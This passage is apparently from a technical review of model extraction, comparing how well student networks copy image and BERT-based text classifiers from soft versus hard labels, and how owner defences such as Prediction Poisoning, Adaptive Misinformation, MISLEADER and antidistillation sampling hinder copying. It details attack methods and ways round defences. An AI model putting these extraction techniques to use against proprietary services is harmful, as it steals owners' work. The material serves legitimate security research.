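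### Why a noisy source can still help

Even if the extra information on foreign inputs is noisy, it can be worth having when the student knows little else. Treat what the student needs to learn as one number. Its in-domain images give an estimate with variance $V$, and the probabilities on foreign images give a separate estimate with expected squared error $E$, including any systematic bias. If the two errors are independent and the in-domain estimate is unbiased, the best weighted average has an expected squared error of

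$$\frac{VE}{V+E}$$

Compared with using the in-domain estimate alone, this reduces the error by a fraction $V/(V+E)$. If $E$ is 0.1 and 500 in-domain images give $V = 0.2$, adding the foreign estimate cuts the error by two thirds. With 5,000 in-domain images, $V$ falls to 0.02 and the same foreign estimate cuts the error by only a sixth, because the in-domain estimate is already more accurate.

This calculation assumes that the student gives each source the best weight, which ordinary training doesn't do. If each estimate were weighted by its number of queries, the foreign estimate would get 99% of the weight in the first case, and the error would fall from 0.2 to about 0.098. In the second case it would get 90% of the weight, and the error would rise from 0.02 to about 0.081. A large enough neural network can avoid some of this harm by learning to treat random pixels and photographs differently.

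Soft labels can therefore produce the better student even when the noise condition holds for many individual labels, meaning that rounding them removes more error than it adds. The condition compares the soft and hard targets for one input, but it doesn't measure how much the student's performance depends on the signal from that input.

### What a boundary reveals outside the domain

The teacher's answers on foreign data can help only if its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is connected to its behaviour on familiar ones. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with boundaries between two classes. Two points are enough to recover a linear boundary with one parameter. More complicated boundaries with five and nine parameters need six and ten points, respectively.

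The location of the queries matters, as a simple example shows. Suppose each input has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the teacher labels an input A whenever $x_2 > a x_1$. The student has to learn $a$. All in-domain inputs have $x_1$ between 0 and 1.

If the same straight line continues outside the domain, foreign queries are very useful because they can determine $a$ more precisely. Finding the height of the boundary to within 0.1 gives $a$ to within 0.1 at $x_1 = 1$ and to within 0.01 at $x_1 = 10$, even though nothing in the teacher's task resembles the second point.

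Now suppose the boundary bends at the edge of the domain, so that its height beyond $x_1 = 1$ is $a + c(x_1 - 1)$. A measurement at $x_1 = 10$ gives $a + 9c$, which does not determine $a$ while $c$ is unknown. A second measurement at $x_1 = 5$ gives $a + 4c$, and the two measurements determine both $a$ and $c$. Each additional bend adds an unknown and requires another measurement, so the student uses queries to learn how the teacher behaves in regions where the student won't be tested.

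Soft labels reduce the number of queries. Suppose the teacher's probability for class A is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x_2 - a x_1)}}$$

and the student knows the steepness $k$. A single probability then gives $a$ exactly, because $\log\frac{p}{1-p} = k(x_2 - a x_1)$. A hard label only says on which side of the boundary the point lies, so at best each query halves the range of possible values. Narrowing that range to 1% of its original width takes seven queries. Real teachers aren't this simple, but the example shows why one soft label can replace several hard ones when the budget contains few useful inputs.

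If the boundary breaks at the edge of the domain and continues somewhere unrelated, no number of foreign queries will reveal $a$.

### A teacher with a false rule

Shafran and colleagues built a teacher with a break of this kind. It answers familiar inputs as usual but unfamiliar ones from a false rule that has no useful connection to the task. The rule is smooth, so similar inputs get similar answers, as they would from an ordinary classifier. These answers therefore look reasonable from outside, and a student can learn the false rule from them.

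The teacher's answers on out-of-domain inputs are useful training targets only when the teacher uses the same learned features, or a continuation of the same boundary, on both kinds of input. An ordinary neural network usually does this to some extent because it has only one set of weights, but the altered teacher is deliberately designed not to.

Hard labels give no protection here because the false rule also changes the top class. Rounding then tends to increase the error, as in the earlier three-class example. If a defence changes the probabilities but keeps the top class, however, the hard label stays the same.

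A smooth false rule is a stronger test than random answers because it produces systematic error that neither averaging nor rounding can remove. Random answers partly cancel when a student averages over similar inputs, and a trainer might notice that nearby inputs get unrelated answers.

Word overlap may connect familiar and unfamiliar text. Shafran and colleagues examined it for MNLI, where one sentence in a pair is more likely to imply the other if the two share many words. Lines of nonsense can share words too, so a teacher that relies on this shortcut could pass it to a student through its answers to nonsense. A student that learned only the shortcut would get some MNLI pairs right without learning what the sentences mean.

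### Cases in which hard labels win

If the value of foreign answers depends on a connection inside the teacher, it should also depend on whether the student can reproduce that connection. *StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) compares students that started from the same pretrained model as the teacher with students that started from a model with different pretraining. The teachers were image transformers adapted to new tasks with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the pretrained model's own weights unchanged. The students learned from 10,000 generated pictures of the teacher's classes.

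| Student's pretrained model | Teacher's task | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the teacher's | 200 bird species | 67.00% | 75.35% |
| Different | 256 kinds of object | 56.69% | 51.75% |

With a shared pretrained model, soft labels gave better results across the tasks. When the pretrained models differed, hard labels did slightly worse on some tasks and better on others, leading by 4.9 points on objects. Wang and colleagues suggest that hard labels may keep the student from overfitting to the generated pictures, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

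A related explanation, the noise account, is that part of a teacher's soft label comes from its pretrained model and has little to do with the new task. A student with the same pretrained model can easily reproduce that part, while a student with a different one has to use its limited trainable weights to imitate it. In a separate test, a student with a different pretrained model was trained on the teacher's own training data. Its predictions differed more from the teacher's on unrelated web pictures than on in-domain test images, which would be expected if the pretrained model strongly influences predictions outside the domain.

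Unrelated pictures also worked much better when the student shared the teacher's pretrained model. On bird species, students trained with the Knockoff Nets method on real web pictures reached 70.95% accuracy with the shared model and 6.77% without it. With generated bird pictures, they reached 75.35% and 45.70%. In-domain content therefore added only about 4 points for students that already had most of the teacher's weights, compared with about 39 points for the others.

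*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey with some experiments of its own, reports another case in which hard labels did better. A teacher for PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of tissue, labelled unrelated images for its students. A table in the survey gives 34.69% accuracy for soft labels and 36.32% for hard labels, while the running text gives 37.06% and 40.15%. The figures conflict, but hard labels lead in both pairs. The lead is at most 3.1 points and both students perform poorly, so the result is weak support for the noise account.

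### Is the teacher mostly a source of labels?

Shafran and colleagues conclude that the success of extraction depends mostly on knowing the teacher's domain, and that a copier who already has in-domain data gets little from the teacher except labels. Their in-domain comparison directly supports this. If true labels train an equally good student just as fast, the teacher's probabilities add little that a human labeller couldn't provide.

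The students' mistakes offer another test. A student that learned much about its particular teacher should repeat the teacher's errors. Oliynyk and colleagues trained students on hard labels for 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the same architecture as the teacher each time. Their accuracy and fidelity figures make it possible to work out what each student did with the test images that its teacher got wrong:

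| Teacher | Teacher's errors in 10,000 images | Student correct | Student repeats the error | Student makes another error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, random starting weights | 824 | 325 | 359 | 140 |
| ResNet-34, random starting weights | 639 | 452 | 135 | 52 |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 286 | 112 | 147 | 27 |

The second student corrected 71% of its teacher's errors, as one would expect if it used the teacher only for labels and learned the task independently. The other two students repeated their teachers' errors much more often. In those pairs, teacher and student had also started the same way, both from random weights or both from ImageNet weights. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that this similarity explains the higher rates. Two models that start the same way may misclassify the same pictures even if neither copies the other, and measuring how often that happens would require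 a student trained on true labels.

Another weakness of the test is that the teachers had also trained on CIFAR-10, so their hard labels for its training images probably contained few mistakes for a student to learn. A test on images that the teacher often mislabels would give a clearer answer.

The teacher can still be valuable as a source of labels. Grading photographs of retinas for diabetic eye disease takes medical training, and a clinic might have many more ungraded photographs than graded ones. Free labels could save such a clinic most of the cost of a classifier.

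The conclusion fits less well when the proxy data are foreign. A house number has no true label in a CIFAR-10 task, so no human labeller could replace the teacher. But the 68% accuracy with SVHN and hard labels doesn't show how much the teacher's answers on the foreign images contributed, because the student also had some in-domain images. Those alone can help a great deal, as Oliynyk and colleagues showed by training a pretrained student on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

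The Copycat students' success is harder to explain by treating the teacher as a labelling service. Some of their success with common objects could come from relevant pictures hidden in the foreign data, because ImageNet and COCO contain many such objects. That explanation is less convincing for handwritten digits, where the student reached 99.6% of its teacher's accuracy after training on everyday photographs. The student must have learned much of what it knew about digits from the teacher's answers to foreign images, and it needed only the top class from each answer.

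## Copying text classifiers with text from other sources

Many text classifiers start from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words in a large body of unlabelled text. Its weights are public. A developer adds a small output layer and then trains the whole network on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. Someone copying the classifier can start from the same public weights, so the student handles language well even before training on the teacher's answers.

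Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied BERT classifiers using Wikipedia text and even random strings of words. Their students' accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when they were trained on hard labels instead of probabilities. In later comparisons on text, the gaps between soft and hard labels were somewhat larger but never above three points, whereas the gaps for images reached almost 37.

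### Wikipedia sentences and random words

Each student received as many queries as its teacher had training examples. The hard-label test used only the Wikipedia queries:

| Task | Classes | Teacher | Random words, soft | Wikipedia, soft | Wikipedia, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST2) | 2 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 3 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 77.1% |
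| Yes-or-no questions on a paragraph (BoolQ) | 2 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% | 66.0% |

Fidelity fell slightly with hard labels on the first two tasks, from 94.9% to 94.2% and from 82.2% to 80.9%. On BoolQ it rose from 72.5% to 73.0%, but the BoolQ comparison is weak evidence because always giving the more common answer is already right 62.1% of the time.

How the queries were built mattered much more. For MNLI, Krishna and colleagues took a Wikipedia sentence and replaced three of its words to make the second sentence of the pair. In one test, a student trained on such pairs reached 76.0% accuracy, compared with 52.0% for a student trained on pairs of unrelated Wikipedia sentences. The teacher had almost always labeled the unrelated pairs neutral or contradictory, so the second student's training data had few examples of one sentence implying another.

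In a fourth task, SQuAD, the model picks out the words in a paragraph that answer a question. Krishna and colleagues used it to measure how much a teacher's output on strange text depends on chance. They trained five teachers that differed only in their random seed and compared their answers using F1, a 0-to-100 measure of word overlap. The average F1 was 96.9 on training questions, 53.0 on questions made from Wikipedia text and 41.2 on random words.

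The seed therefore changed the answers themselves and not just the confidence behind them, so hard labels can't remove this noise.

Students seem to have learned few of their teachers' arbitrary answers. On new Wikipedia queries, a student's answers had an overlap of only 59.2 with its teacher's, not much more than the 53.0 between two separately trained teachers. On real questions the overlap was 86.6, so the student had learned much of what the teacher knew about the task.

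Students trained on queries where the five teachers agreed were also better than students trained on randomly chosen queries. Someone with access to only one teacher can't select queries this way.

### The same queries with both labels

The clearest comparison on text comes from *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021). Its four teachers sorted Yelp reviews into positive and negative, AG News articles into four topics, American Trustpilot reviews (TP-US) by a five-point rating, and blog posts into ten topics. The paper queried the AG News teacher with news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and the other three with Amazon reviews. Teachers and students started from BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT.

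| Task | Queries | Teacher | Hard labels | Soft, T = 0.5 | Soft, T = 1 | Soft, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 520,000 | 95.6% | 93.7% | 93.8% | 94.1% | 94.5% |
| AG News | 112,000 | 94.5% | 90.0% | 90.3% | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| TP-US | 22,142 | 85.5% | 84.6% | 85.1% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Blog | 7,098 | 97.1% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 88.2% | 86.7% |

Soft labels at temperature 1 did better on all four tasks, by 0.4 to 2.6 points. The smallest gap, on Yelp, amounts to only four of the 1,000 test reviews.

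Flattening the probabilities raised accuracy by another 0.4 points on Yelp and AG News. Yelp has only two classes, so the gain there can't come from showing which classes resemble each other. Flatter labels may have made differences in the teacher's confidence easier to learn, or kept the student from becoming overconfident.

The Blog result is harder to interpret. Hard labels lowered the student's accuracy by 2.6 points, but slightly sharpening the probabilities lowered it by 2.5 and flattening them lowered it by 1.5. Adding a little random noise lowered it by 2.3, even though the noise lowered the teacher's own accuracy by less than a point. If almost any change to the probabilities lowers the student's accuracy this much, most of the apparent loss from hard labels may have little to do with discarding the lower-ranked classes. Hard labels were only 1.1 points worse than the flattened labels.

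*Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2021) gives the same soft- and hard-label figures for Blog and TP-US, as averages over five trials. The two papers share authors and the figures match to the decimal, so this isn't an independent replication. But the averaging makes it less likely that the Blog result came from a single lucky training run.

Chen and colleagues add one new comparison, on a smaller AG News set with about a tenth as many training articles. The teacher was only 80.0% accurate. Students reached 69.1% with hard labels and 72.0% with soft ones. Sharpening the probabilities gave 72.3%, and flattening them gave 72.5%. This is better evidence for soft labels than the Blog result, because all three temperatures beat the hard label by similar amounts. A less accurate teacher is probably also less certain, so keeping only its top class would discard more information.

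### How far the text is from the task

He and colleagues queried every teacher with both foreign collections and with its own training texts, using soft labels throughout:

| Task | Teacher's own texts | Amazon reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.7% | 94.1% | 91.1% |
| AG News | 94.5% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| TP-US | 86.5% | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| Blog | 96.8% | 88.2% | 83.1% |

Reviews worked better for the review tasks and news for the news task. On the Blog task, where the texts are neither reviews nor news, both collections worked much less well than the teacher's own texts. Chen and colleagues measured how much of each test set's vocabulary also occurred in the queries. On all four tasks, the collection that shared more words with the test set produced the better student, although on Blog the overlap differed by only 2.5 points.

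Text from a more distant domain also requires more queries. With half as many queries to the Blog teacher, the student trained on reviews still reached 84.6% accuracy, but the one trained on news reached only 32.9%.

The same pattern holds for hard labels. Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *MeaeQ*, sent 800 texts to a teacher that classifies film reviews from IMDB. Average fidelity was 66.8% with Wikipedia sentences, 77.4% with short film reviews from another collection and 85.6% with IMDB reviews.

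Unrelated text can be spread as unevenly over the teacher's classes as unrelated photographs. When Dai and colleagues sent random Wikipedia sentences to a hate-speech detector, it returned one class up to 30 times as often as the other. Soft labels could in principle help by showing which of the sentences labelled harmless had a slightly higher probability of being hate speech, but these experiments used only hard labels.

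### When the teacher's answers are noisier than the student's

He and colleagues also added random Gaussian noise to the teacher's probabilities before anyone saw them. At the highest noise level, every student became more accurate than the noisy teacher that had trained it:

| Task | Teacher, no noise | Teacher, noise | Student, no noise | Student, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.6% | 87.8% | 94.1% | 92.5% |
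| AG News | 94.5% | 76.4% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| TP-US | 85.5% | 63.2% | 85.3% | 82.7% |
| Blog | 97.1% | 62.2% | 88.2% | 81.8% |

He and colleagues were surprised by this and left the explanation to future work, but averaging over queries accounts for it well. The noisy teacher answers each test review with a single draw of noise. The student learns from thousands of answers, whose separate draws of noise largely cancel out.

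Suppose, for example, that a two-class teacher is certain of its answer, and the noise on each probability has a standard deviation of 0.5. The wrong class gets the higher score when its noise exceeds the right class's noise by more than 1, which happens 7.9% of the time. On Yelp this would lower the teacher's accuracy from 95.6% to about 88.4%, close to the measured 87.8%. The paper calls 0.5 the variance, but this Yelp result fits a standard deviation much better. If a student averages the answers to four similar reviews, the chance that the wrong class gets the higher score drops from 7.9% to 0.2%.

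This kind of noise is easy to tolerate because it is drawn anew for each query. The experiment doesn't show that soft labels still work well when the teacher makes systematic errors, as it can on unfamiliar text.

The experiment also doesn't show whether rounding the noisy probabilities to hard labels would have helped. All four students trained on very noisy probabilities did worse than the students trained on hard labels, but those hard labels came from the teacher's outputs without added noise. A fair test would compute hard labels from the noisy probabilities, or use noise that leaves the top class unchanged.

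### Noise that keeps the top class

Xu, He and colleagues (2021) ran the second of these tests in *Student Surpasses Teacher*. Their teachers learned to classify long IMDB reviews as positive or negative. One started from BERT and the other from RoBERTa, a related language model. The students started from BERT and learned from the teachers' answers to short film reviews or to sentences about finance. Whenever the added noise changed the top class, the researchers redrew the noise, so it never affected the hard label.

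| Teacher | Text | Teacher's accuracy | Hard labels | Soft labels | Soft labels, strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Short reviews | 87.92% | 88.58% | 90.44% | 89.35% |
| RoBERTa | Short reviews | 89.40% | 90.12% | 90.12% | 89.23% |
| BERT | Finance | 74.94% | 80.25% | 82.03% | 81.72% |
| RoBERTa | Finance | 80.00% | 85.57% | 87.85% | 84.41% |

Without noise, soft labels did better than hard labels in three of the four comparisons and tied in the fourth. With the weakest noise, soft labels did better in all four. With the strongest noise, hard labels did better for both students of the RoBERTa teacher, by 0.9 and 1.2 points, but worse for both students of the BERT teacher.

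This is the setting in which rounding should help, because the noise was large but did not change the top class. Even so, the benefit was small and appeared in only half the cases. Redrawing rejected the draws that most favoured the wrong class, so the noise was milder than it looks.

Unlike the other students, these were tested on the new kind of text and not on the teacher's, which was IMDB reviews. Xu and colleagues assumed that a company copying a classifier would want to use it on its own customers' text. Short reviews and financial sentences also have true labels in the teacher's classes, unlike house numbers sent to a CIFAR-10 teacher. The results don't directly measure how well the students would do on the teacher's original task.

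The differences are also small for a finance test set of 396 sentences. The largest gap between soft and hard labels, 2.3 points, amounts to about nine sentences. Another table in the same paper lists 83.59% for what appears to be the same student trained on the BERT teacher's soft labels, 1.6 points higher than the figure above.

All the students trained on clean labels matched or beat their teachers on the new text, and the gains were larger with commercial services. Google Cloud's sentiment classifier got 68.4% of the financial sentences right and IBM's got 58.7%, while students trained on their soft labels reached 83.9% and 85.0%. Xu and colleagues attribute the gains to the student's adaptation to the new domain. They didn't train hard-label students on these services, so we don't know whether the probabilities contributed.

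### Why the gap is smaller than with images

Most of these text tasks have few classes, so soft labels have less information to add to hard ones. In the main comparison by He and colleagues, the advantage of soft labels rises with the number of classes, from 0.4 points with two classes to 0.5 with four, 0.7 with five and 2.6 with ten. But the number of queries falls as the number of classes rises, and the Blog figure is doubtful for the reasons above. The traffic-sign results also showed that the number of classes doesn't fully explain the advantage.

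Another likely reason is that fine-tuned language models are often nearly certain of their answers. *Distilling BERT into Simple Neural Networks with Unlabeled Transfer Data* (2019) found only a narrow gap between soft and hard labels and attributed it to BERT's extreme confidence, which made its probabilities almost the same as hard labels. Krishna and colleagues print several nonsense sentence pairs for which the teacher gave one class a probability above 98%. If such an answer is arbitrary, the soft label misleads the student almost as much as the hard label.

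The sentiment teacher was less confident on some random strings of words. Its top probability for these was around 80%, so the soft and hard labels could differ more. Krishna and colleagues didn't test hard labels on random words, so their comparison leaves out the text most likely to produce noisy probabilities.

Pretraining probably shrinks the gap between soft and hard labels, because a student that comes close to its teacher with either label has little left to gain from the probabilities. Krishna and colleagues trained a question-answering network without a pretrained language model on the BERT teacher's answers. It scored 79.5 F1 with real questions but only 58.9 with questions from Wikipedia text. A BERT student trained on Wikipedia text scored 86.1 on the same task, within five points of its teacher.

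Soft labels could have an advantage when the student starts from the same pretrained weights as the teacher. In *StolenLoRA*, soft labels worked best when student and teacher had the same pretrained model. Krishna and colleagues' results on MNLI are compatible with this. Their BERT-base student reached 75.7% accuracy with a BERT-base teacher but 72.5% with a BERT-large one. They didn't repeat that test with hard labels.

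The queries in most of these comparisons were also fairly close to the task. Amazon reviews are positive or negative in much the same way as Yelp reviews, so the teacher's probabilities for them are likely to be meaningful. Wikipedia sentences are less like film reviews, but the gap there was still only 0.1 points, so closeness alone doesn't explain why hard labels did so well.

A harder test would use unrelated text, many classes and students without a pretrained language model. Pal, Gupta and colleagues came close to this in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), where they copied small convolutional text classifiers using about 89,000 Wikipedia sentences. Hard labels alone gave 90.1% fidelity on AG News and 77.8% on a task that sorts questions into six types. Soft labels raised fidelity by 2.8 to 14.2 points on four image tasks in the same paper, but the paper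 doesn't compare soft and hard labels on text.

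## Probabilities altered by the teacher's owner

Many honest users of a classifier look only at its top class, while someone copying it can train on every probability. An owner can therefore distort the probabilities without changing the top class. Those users get the same answers as before, but the owner has deliberately made the soft label noisier than the hard label.

### Noise aimed at the student

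In *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019), the owner chooses the distortion that should most mislead a student. The owner looks for altered probabilities $\tilde p$ that turn the student's training step as far as possible from the direction the true output $p$ would give it:

$$\max_{\tilde p}\ \left\lVert \frac{G^\top \tilde p}{\lVert G^\top \tilde p\rVert} - \frac{G^\top p}{\lVert G^\top p\rVert}\right\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k |\tilde p_k - p_k| \le d$$

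Each row of $G$ is the gradient of the student's log-probability for one class with respect to the student's weights. The limit $d$ caps the total change in the probabilities, which can never exceed 2. A stricter version of the defence also requires $\tilde p$ to keep the original top class. The owner can't see the student's weights, so they compute $G$ from a stand-in network. A stand-in with random, untrained weights worked best.

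Suppose the true output is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the owner returns (0.5, 0.05, 0.45), a total change of 0.7. Class 1 still comes first, but the other two classes have swapped places. The table shows how each label would push the scores of a student that still gives every class a probability of one third:

| Label | Push on the three scores | Angle from the original push |
|---|---|---|
| Original, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | +0.27, −0.03, −0.23 | 0° |
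| Altered, (0.5, 0.05, 0.45) | +0.17, −0.28, +0.12 | 78° |
| Hard, (1, 0, 0) | +0.67, −0.33, −0.33 | 23° |

Distance alone is an incomplete test of which label is better. The altered label is still closer to the original than the hard label is, with a squared distance of 0.195 against 0.26. But the altered label raises the score of the least likely class, while the hard label pushes too far in roughly the right direction.

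The alteration also cuts class 1's lead over the runner-up from 0.3 to 0.05, so a student that copies the altered probabilities with small errors may rank class 3 first.

The distortions in the experiments were milder than in this example. Orekondy and colleagues measured the angle in a test where the owner knew the student's exact weights. At settings that kept the CIFAR-10 teacher's accuracy within 10% of its original value, the angle averaged 24.9°. The student still learned from the altered labels, but more slowly.

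### Hard labels undo the damage

In the main tests, the students trained on 50,000 images from other collections. For example, the student of a teacher that classifies digits trained on handwritten letters. With soft labels from the version that may change the top class, this student's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the teacher's fell by less than one point. For a teacher that classifies 200 bird species, the student's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the teacher's fell by 2 points.

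The stricter version, which keeps the top class, also cut the accuracy of soft-label students by at least 20% on all six tasks. But students that trained on only the top class recovered much of the lost accuracy, and in some cases all of it. Hard labels were also the student's best option on CIFAR-10 against the version that may change the top class, but the student's accuracy was still 9 points lower than without the defence.

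*MisGUIDE* (Gurve, Behera and colleagues, 2024) reports results for ModelGuard, another defence that alters the output. A student reached 75.1% accuracy when trained directly on the returned probabilities and 83.5% when trained on only the top class.

A defence that preserves the top class leaves the hard labels unchanged, so a student that uses only hard labels gets the same training data with or without the defence. Against a copier who knows this, the defence can remove at most the ordinary advantage of soft labels over hard ones. Orekondy and colleagues measured that advantage without any defence and found that switching to hard labels lowered accuracy by 0.2% on CIFAR-10 and by up to 23.4% on birds. The defence is therefore nearly useless for the CIFAR-10 teacher but could still protect the bird teacher.

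The same measurements help separate the effects of deliberate noise from those of natural noise. Although the images already came from outside the teachers' domain, hard labels gave no advantage on CIFAR-10 or birds until the owner altered the probabilities. The direction of the noise also mattered, since the defence worked poorly when the researchers moved the probabilities towards a random class instead of the most misleading one. This agrees with the results of He and colleagues, whose text students learned well despite random noise.

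Prediction Poisoning therefore confirms that hard labels can train a better student than soft labels when noise in the teacher's probabilities misleads the student without changing the top class. It doesn't show that ordinary teachers produce such noise. Their errors on unfamiliar inputs may be systematic, but normal training doesn't push those errors in the direction that harms a student most.

### Wrong answers for unusual inputs

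The owner has to change the top class for some inputs to make hard labels less useful. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, do this only for inputs that look foreign. They identify these inputs by the teacher's highest probability, which tends to be lower on unfamiliar images. To widen the difference, they train the teacher to give flat probabilities on a set of outside images.

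If the highest probability $p_{\max}$ falls below a threshold $\tau$, a second network trained to give wrong answers takes over. The returned output is

$$p' = (1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,\hat p, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{1000(p_{\max}-\tau)}}$$

where $\hat p$ comes from the second network. The switch is almost instant. An input that clears the threshold by 0.01 gets practically the true output, and one that misses it by 0.01 gets practically the false one.

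On a task with 17 kinds of flower, a teacher with no defence had 98.2% accuracy. When either Prediction Poisoning or Adaptive Misinformation was set so that the teacher kept about 91% accuracy, the student reached 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning and 14.3% under Adaptive Misinformation.

Changing the top class can also make soft labels the better choice again. At its strongest settings, Prediction Poisoning reduced the teacher's accuracy to zero, but soft-label students still reached close to 50% on the digit and flower tasks. Kariyappa and Qureshi explain that the altered probabilities were still correlated with the original ones. Rounding to a hard label erases that information when a wrong class comes first, as in the earlier three-class example. When Kariyappa and Qureshi used images from another domain to copy teachers, hard labels worked worse than soft labels against both defences,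 unlike in the CIFAR-10 result from *Prediction Poisoning*.

This kind of defence harms honest users when it raises false alarms. A blurred photograph or an unusual flower may get a low top probability even when the teacher's answer is right, and the defence then replaces that answer with a deliberately wrong one. Accuracy on a standard test set can hide this harm, because the defence affects few users with ordinary inputs but may often affect those with unusual ones.

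MisGUIDE tries to reduce the cost by using a separate image model to detect foreign inputs and by giving random answers to only some of them. Gurve and colleagues set the probability of a random answer to 0.7. They tested the defence on CIFAR-10 against DisGUIDE, a copying method that generates its own images and works with either kind of label:

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy for honest users | Student, soft labels | Student, hard labels |
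|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 94.2% | 87.5% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 77.2% | 13.4% | 22.6% |
| MisGUIDE | 91.8% | 24.3% | 27.3% |

Adaptive Misinformation stopped the student most effectively here, but it also raised the teacher's error rate from 4.5% to 22.8%. Kariyappa and Qureshi report an increase of less than half a percentage point in their own tests, so the result depends heavily on the settings.

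Hard labels gave better results than soft labels under both defences, but neither produced a useful copy. The order reversed with photographs chosen by the Knockoff Nets procedure, where MisGUIDE held the student to 15.2% accuracy with soft labels and 13.6% with hard labels. As with the false rule in Shafran and colleagues' altered teacher, rounding the probabilities to hard labels does little to protect the student once the top class is wrong.

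### When the queries look normal

A defence that looks for inputs from another domain fails if the copier has inputs like those of honest users. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, argue that this is increasingly likely, because owners train large models on broad public data that copiers may also have. Their defence therefore treats every query alike.

The owner replaces the teacher with new models trained for two competing goals, matching the original teacher on its training data and being hard for a simulated student to copy. The simulated student learns from cropped, recoloured and otherwise changed versions of the training images, which substitute for the queries a real copier would send. The service then averages the probabilities of three such models with different architectures.

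Cheng, Zhu and colleagues tested this against two copying methods that generate their own images. The soft-label method, from Truong and colleagues, used 20 million queries for CIFAR-10 and 200 million for CIFAR-100, while the hard-label method used 8 million and 10 million. The methods differ in more than the label, so the figures below show how each defence affects each method but can't establish which type of label is better.

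| Defence | Soft-label method, CIFAR-10 | Soft-label method, CIFAR-100 | Hard-label method, CIFAR-10 | Hard-label method, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 58.7% | 84.7% | 72.6% |
| Random noise | 84.3% | 41.7% | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| Prediction Poisoning | 78.1% | 38.7% | 84.1% | 71.8% |
| MISLEADER | 40.7% | 15.3% | 71.0% | 55.8% |

MISLEADER lowered the student's accuracy by 46.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 43.4 on CIFAR-100 when the student was trained on soft labels, and by 13.6 and 16.8 points when it was trained on hard labels. Prediction Poisoning lowered accuracy by 9.3 and 20.0 points with soft labels, but by less than one point with hard labels.

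MISLEADER can hurt hard-label students because its new models don't have to match the original teacher's top class on every image. For honest users, accuracy on the standard tests rose from 94.9% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.7% to 78.2% on CIFAR-100, probably because averaging several models improves their predictions.

Random noise harmed the soft-label student on CIFAR-100 almost as much as Prediction Poisoning did, which seems to conflict with the weak effect of random changes in the earlier tests. One possible reason is that this copying method also uses the teacher's probabilities to decide which images to generate. Noise can then spoil the student's inputs as well as its labels, so this result is poor evidence of how noisy labels alone affect the student.

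### Altering the text of a language model

A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution. A student trained on the text receives only the drawn tokens. An owner who wants to hinder such a student has to change the text itself, so honest users have no unaltered top class to rely on.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change the distribution before each draw. If the teacher gives token $x$ the probability $p(x)$, the altered probability is proportional to

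$$\exp\!\big(\tfrac{1}{T}\log p(x) + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(x)\big)$$

Here $\hat\Delta(x)$ estimates how much training on that token would raise a stand-in student's loss on a chosen task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at $T=1$, and the added term is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The probabilities become 0.36 and 0.64, so the teacher now usually writes the token it originally ranked second.

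On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the altered teacher could keep 70% accuracy while its text left the student worse than before distillation. Raising the temperature had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. But the altered teacher's text can be damaged even when its final answer is correct. In one published example, the teacher repeated the word "fiber" and said it could handle only a certain kind of software request, then correctly solved a problem about selling paintings.

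Later work tries to limit this harm to readers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of the reasoning, and *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) aims to keep the reasoning fluent. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the reasoning after the teacher produces it. This lowered student accuracy on one general-knowledge test to about 10%, close to chance.

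These results come from students trained on text and don't compare soft with hard labels. They also depend on what the copier can do. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows that antidistillation sampling can look effective or ineffective depending on assumptions about the copier.

*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) instead protects the scores that some services return with the text. It transforms them to reduce $I(X;Z\mid Y)$, the information that the scores $Z$ carry about the input $X$ once the label $Y$ is known. Even if this quantity reached zero, the label would reveal as much as before, so this method has the same limit as Prediction Poisoning.

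*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged and alters only the random draws. Each account gets answers with the usual distribution, but similar requests from different accounts share randomness. In the simplest version, which generates outputs without prompts, 50 accounts making 20,000 requests each would together get 20,000 separate draws instead of a million, and the repeated answers would give a student nothing more to average over.

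The version for language models links similar prompts. A student based on the open language model Llama-3.1-8B solved 43.6% of the GSM8K problems before distillation, 73.4% after training on independently drawn answers, and 62.7% after training on linked answers. Another student scored 56.7%, 72.0% and 65.2% on a programming test in the same three conditions.

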